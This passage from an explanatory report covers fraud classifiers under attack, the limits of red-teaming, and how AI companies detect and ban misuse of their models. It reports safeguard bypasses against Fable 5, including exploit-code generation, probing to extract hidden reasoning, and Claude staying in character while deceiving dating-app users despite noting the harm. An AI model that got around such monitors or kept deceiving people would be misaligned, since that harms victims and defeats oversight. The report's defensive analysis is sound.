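| Behavioural, no updates | 78.2% | 77.3% | 16.9 |
| Behavioural, all past data | 69.3% | 66.6% | 18.7 |
| Behavioural, last three years | 68.8% | 67.5% | 17.5 |

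Without updates, accuracy under attack fell further as the gap between training and testing grew. For declared features, cumulative retraining raised accuracy under attack by only 1.9 points, although it cut the measured loss from 9.6 points to 1.4. The loss for each approach was measured against that approach's own same-year accuracy, so much of the apparent recovery probably comes from a lower starting point.

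With behavioural features, cumulative retraining made the classifiers worse even when nobody attacked them. The study suggests that old examples may dilute what a classifier learns about recent apps. That can't be the whole explanation, because classifiers trained on only the last three years did about as badly.

Retraining on newer data therefore does not reliably restore robustness. Retraining on simulated attacks worked well in Milan against the attack it was designed for, but the Android study did not test it. Lunghi and colleagues warn that training against one kind of attack typically gives no guarantee against others, and may reduce accuracy for no benefit if the expected attack never comes. The Android attack changed only the recorded features, and some of the altered records may not correspond to a working app.

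### Attacks that the testers do not think of

A red team can find only the attacks its members think of, and a simulated fraudster is limited to the moves its programmers allow. The Virginia program could not choose which shop to use, so it could not have discovered that using a particular shop was an advantage. The Milan attacker always took over a customer's account, so a bank that kept repeating the test would not discover authorised push payment scams, in which customers make the payments themselves.

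Red teams also can't measure how common an attack is. A team chooses its attempts to find weaknesses, so getting 30 of 100 past a classifier does not mean 30% of real fraud gets through. Criminals may never have used some of those attacks. The bank still needs customers' disputes and random checks to find out which weaknesses cost money.

The Milan and Virginia studies simulated both the thefts and the savings, so they can't show how much a bank would save by fixing the weaknesses a red team finds. A bank could fix a random half of the weaknesses and compare later losses from the fixed and unfixed ones, but fraudsters could spoil the comparison by moving to the unfixed ones. Scammers can do the same when an ad company tests two models side by side.

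## How AI companies detect misuse of their models

A company that sells access to a language model can often read a scam message while the scammer is drafting it, which a bank or an email provider can't do. But the scammer then sends the message by WhatsApp, Telegram or text message, and the company seldom learns who received it or whether anyone paid. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both prohibit fraud and publish reports on some of the customers they have banned for it. They choose the cases themselves, and outsiders can't check most of the details. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

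### From a flagged conversation to a ban

Anthropic runs classifiers on customers' requests and Claude's responses, either before or after the customer receives the response, according to its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). Classifiers that run beforehand can block a response, while those that run afterwards can only alert investigators, who look for other accounts run by the same people and ban all the accounts together.

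A separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, the system instructs Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude returns the kind of any harm it finds, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. The results of processing the conversation are still in memory, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output.

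On Claude Fable 5, a model released that month, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier supplied the labels, so harmful conversations that both missed don't count as errors. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, about 7% of flagged conversations would be harmful at these rates, so the priority score matters to the people who review the alerts. Whatever misleads Claude when it answers may also mislead it when it assesses the answer. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

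A classifier that looks for scams can mistakenly flag the scammers' intended victims, because people who ask a model to check a suspicious message may include the same text as the scammers. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that people use ChatGPT to check suspicious messages millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. A classifier that flagged both kinds of conversation could therefore be wrong up to three times in four.

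### Two fraud operations

A Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy coins to keep chatting. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media, since Claude could do neither.

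Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, with no sign of the charges or the false advertising. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, the model's written reasoning mentioned the harm, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness, but the reply still stayed in character. Self-assessment, which came into use two months later, might have triggered an alert based on such reasoning.

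The accounts showed more signs of misuse than the conversations did. Most belonged to networks of Chinese resellers, whose accounts Anthropic often catches with general checks for account abuse. Anthropic doesn't explain how it first found the studio. It banned the accounts, including those of the studio's employees, and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI companies. The studio was already using other developers' models to suggest replies for its paid workers and to edit profile pictures, so it had alternatives to Claude. Anthropic doesn't report whether the studio returned or moved the work Claude had done to another provider.

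OpenAI found the second operation through a lead from WhatsApp. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of accounts, probably in or near Poipet, Cambodia, that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. The scammers used ChatGPT to create personas, translate messages and produce images of forged documents. Their messages suggest that they had hundreds of targets and that some lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared evidence with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the network to regain access. OpenAI doesn't say whether the network tried to return.

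Outside leads matter because the harm happens on other companies' services. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes an investigation that began with a tip from Meta, which owns WhatsApp. Another Cambodian operation exposed itself by texting one of OpenAI's investigators. Once investigators have found an account, its everyday use can confirm the misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam in which a user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation.

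### Whether bans last

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that scam centres very often try to start again after a ban and change some of their behaviour, but it didn't say how many succeed. The best-documented returns after a ban involve misuse other than fraud. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that supplied Claude to researchers, some of them working on dangerous viruses, in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days and also began sending biology questions to more permissive models. In another case, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of copying Claude's abilities into its own models. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

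Some operators use several companies' models at once, and the companies warn each other. After OpenAI reported a repeat offender on its own service, Anthropic found an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics, 50 at a time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

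A refusal does not necessarily stop the work either. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which OpenAI took as a sign that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

Neither company regularly publishes how long an operation runs before a ban. In one of Anthropic's cases, a criminal with a stolen key used a company's AI account to attack other organisations for about three weeks. As with stolen Facebook accounts, the traffic came from an account with a legitimate history.

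### Updating the classifiers

Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use. Fable 5's classifiers pass risky requests to a weaker model, and the user is told when this happens. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past these safeguards. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the public programme drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. That is one attempt every 36 seconds, so many were presumably small variations, and the total is a poor measure of how many different ideas people tried. Nobody found a universal bypass, roughly one that works for many kinds of harmful request, but two bypasses worked for specific, simpler tasks.

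Researchers at Amazon then found a bypass that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US government imposed export controls in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the government lifted the controls after 19 days and that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 19 days give a rough idea of how long a company under pressure takes to build and test such a fix.

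Tests with fixed attacks overstate protection against attackers who adapt. The 99% figure measures how well the classifier handles a technique that Anthropic already knew about, and Anthropic has since opened a programme for reporting new techniques. It has also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is.

The biology classifier had the opposite problem. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions going to a weaker model, because Anthropic thought a single miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the classifier over several weeks:

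1. Staff rewrote its "constitution", the written rules on what to block and what to allow, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment.
2. They produced new training data based on those rules.
3. They retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and those for research with both beneficial and dangerous uses.

In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. If the new classifier still catches everything the company wants to block, at most about 15% of the earlier switches were necessary. Switches were less common across all topics combined than in biology. SecurityWeek reported in June that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions had none. In the system card for Fable 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence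 of a critical-severity bypass.

Investigations of real customers also lead to new classifiers. Anthropic recently added classifiers for explosives and weapons development, and says it improved its safeguards using what it learned from customers who were writing weapons software. Apart from one case of copying the model's abilities, it found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the nine months its September report covers. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since Fable 5 was generally available for only about two of those months and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

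### How the conditions compare with spam and card fraud

| | Email spam | Card fraud | Scams that use AI models | Rare, severe misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Nearly half of all email | One or two payments in 1,000 | Common, but no published share | Very few known cases |
| Arrival of labels | Often as soon as a user opens the message | Days to months | After a tip or an investigation, if at all | Possibly never |
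| Cost of one miss | Usually slight irritation | The value of the payment | Part of a victim's loss | Possibly many deaths |
| Private testing | Possible with a downloaded filter | Each test risks losing the card | Tests leave a record with the provider | Tests leave a record with the provider |
| Uncontrolled alternative | None for reaching a given mailbox | Less protected shops and countries | Openly released models | Openly released models, if capable enough |

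Ordinary scams are common enough to train a classifier on. OpenAI's figures for people checking suspicious messages imply that scammers use ChatGPT at least hundreds of thousands of times a month. Labels are harder to get, because the victim of a romance scam rarely knows which model wrote the messages and has no reason to contact its maker, whereas a cardholder can dispute a payment with the bank. Most labels therefore come from the company's own classifiers and investigators. This is selective labelling, as with payments that a bank blocks, and an operation that nobody flags never becomes a training example. Tips from other companies provide some of the missing labels.

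Anyone who probes Claude's safeguards has to do it on Anthropic's systems, which gives Anthropic an advantage over the makers of free spam filters, whose opponents could test messages at home. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests to find ones that revealed Claude's hidden reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic could study the whole search afterwards, but the record didn't prevent the campaign. The attacker also gets each answer immediately, whereas Instagram kept some sellers of followers from noticing its response by delaying it for a day.

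The largest difference is that attackers have alternatives. A spammer who wants to reach a Gmail user has to get past Gmail, but a scammer can write the message with any model, or with none. Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on their own computers, where no company checks the requests or can close the account. One consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but did not affect the system.

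OpenAI has found that scammers mostly use its models for simple work such as translation, so losing access to ChatGPT may not hinder them much. Spam written by language models could therefore keep growing even if every major provider had an excellent classifier. Yet operators keep returning to the large providers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT, although a broader Chinese strategy for such campaigns emphasises local models. OpenAI could not determine why they chose ChatGPT. If convenience is the reason, bans hinder scammers, but probably only slightly.

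### Harms with few examples to learn from

Misuse detection differs from spam and fraud detection when one miss could be disastrous. Suppose wrongly blocking a request costs a user $1, and letting a scammer's request through costs victims $50. Blocking is better if the probability of a scam exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If a miss would cause $1 billion of harm, the threshold falls to about one in a billion. No classifier can estimate probabilities that small, so the company has to block whole subjects, as Anthropic initially did with biology.

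AI companies can't wait for real examples of the most dangerous misuse before training classifiers to detect it. A bank can afford to lose money on the first hundred cases of a new fraud and then train on them, but nobody would accept that for biological weapons. Companies therefore have to get both their training data and their tests from written rules, experts and red teams. If a classifier blocks all 300 harmful requests in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, and even that limit applies only to requests like the ones tested.

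Even real cases may not yield usable labels. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One researcher, whom it had banned earlier for using Claude from an unsupported country, was building an atlas of animal venoms to develop painkillers. The same work could help someone design a paralysing agent. Anthropic's classifier had let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. More examples would not solve the labelling problem, since two people with opposite intentions can send the same request.

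The classifiers did limit the help available to another researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. They blocked the work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used only the weakest ones, which Anthropic judges provided mainly clerical help. Blocking works best in cases like this, where the strongest models can do something that the alternatives can't.

For the ambiguous cases, Anthropic now favours limiting its most capable biology models to verified users. Like sender authentication in email, verification relies on evidence that is harder to change than the wording of a message. But the people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, some at credible institutions, and Anthropic doesn't claim they intended harm. Checking their identities would confirm where they work, but not how someone might eventually use their results.
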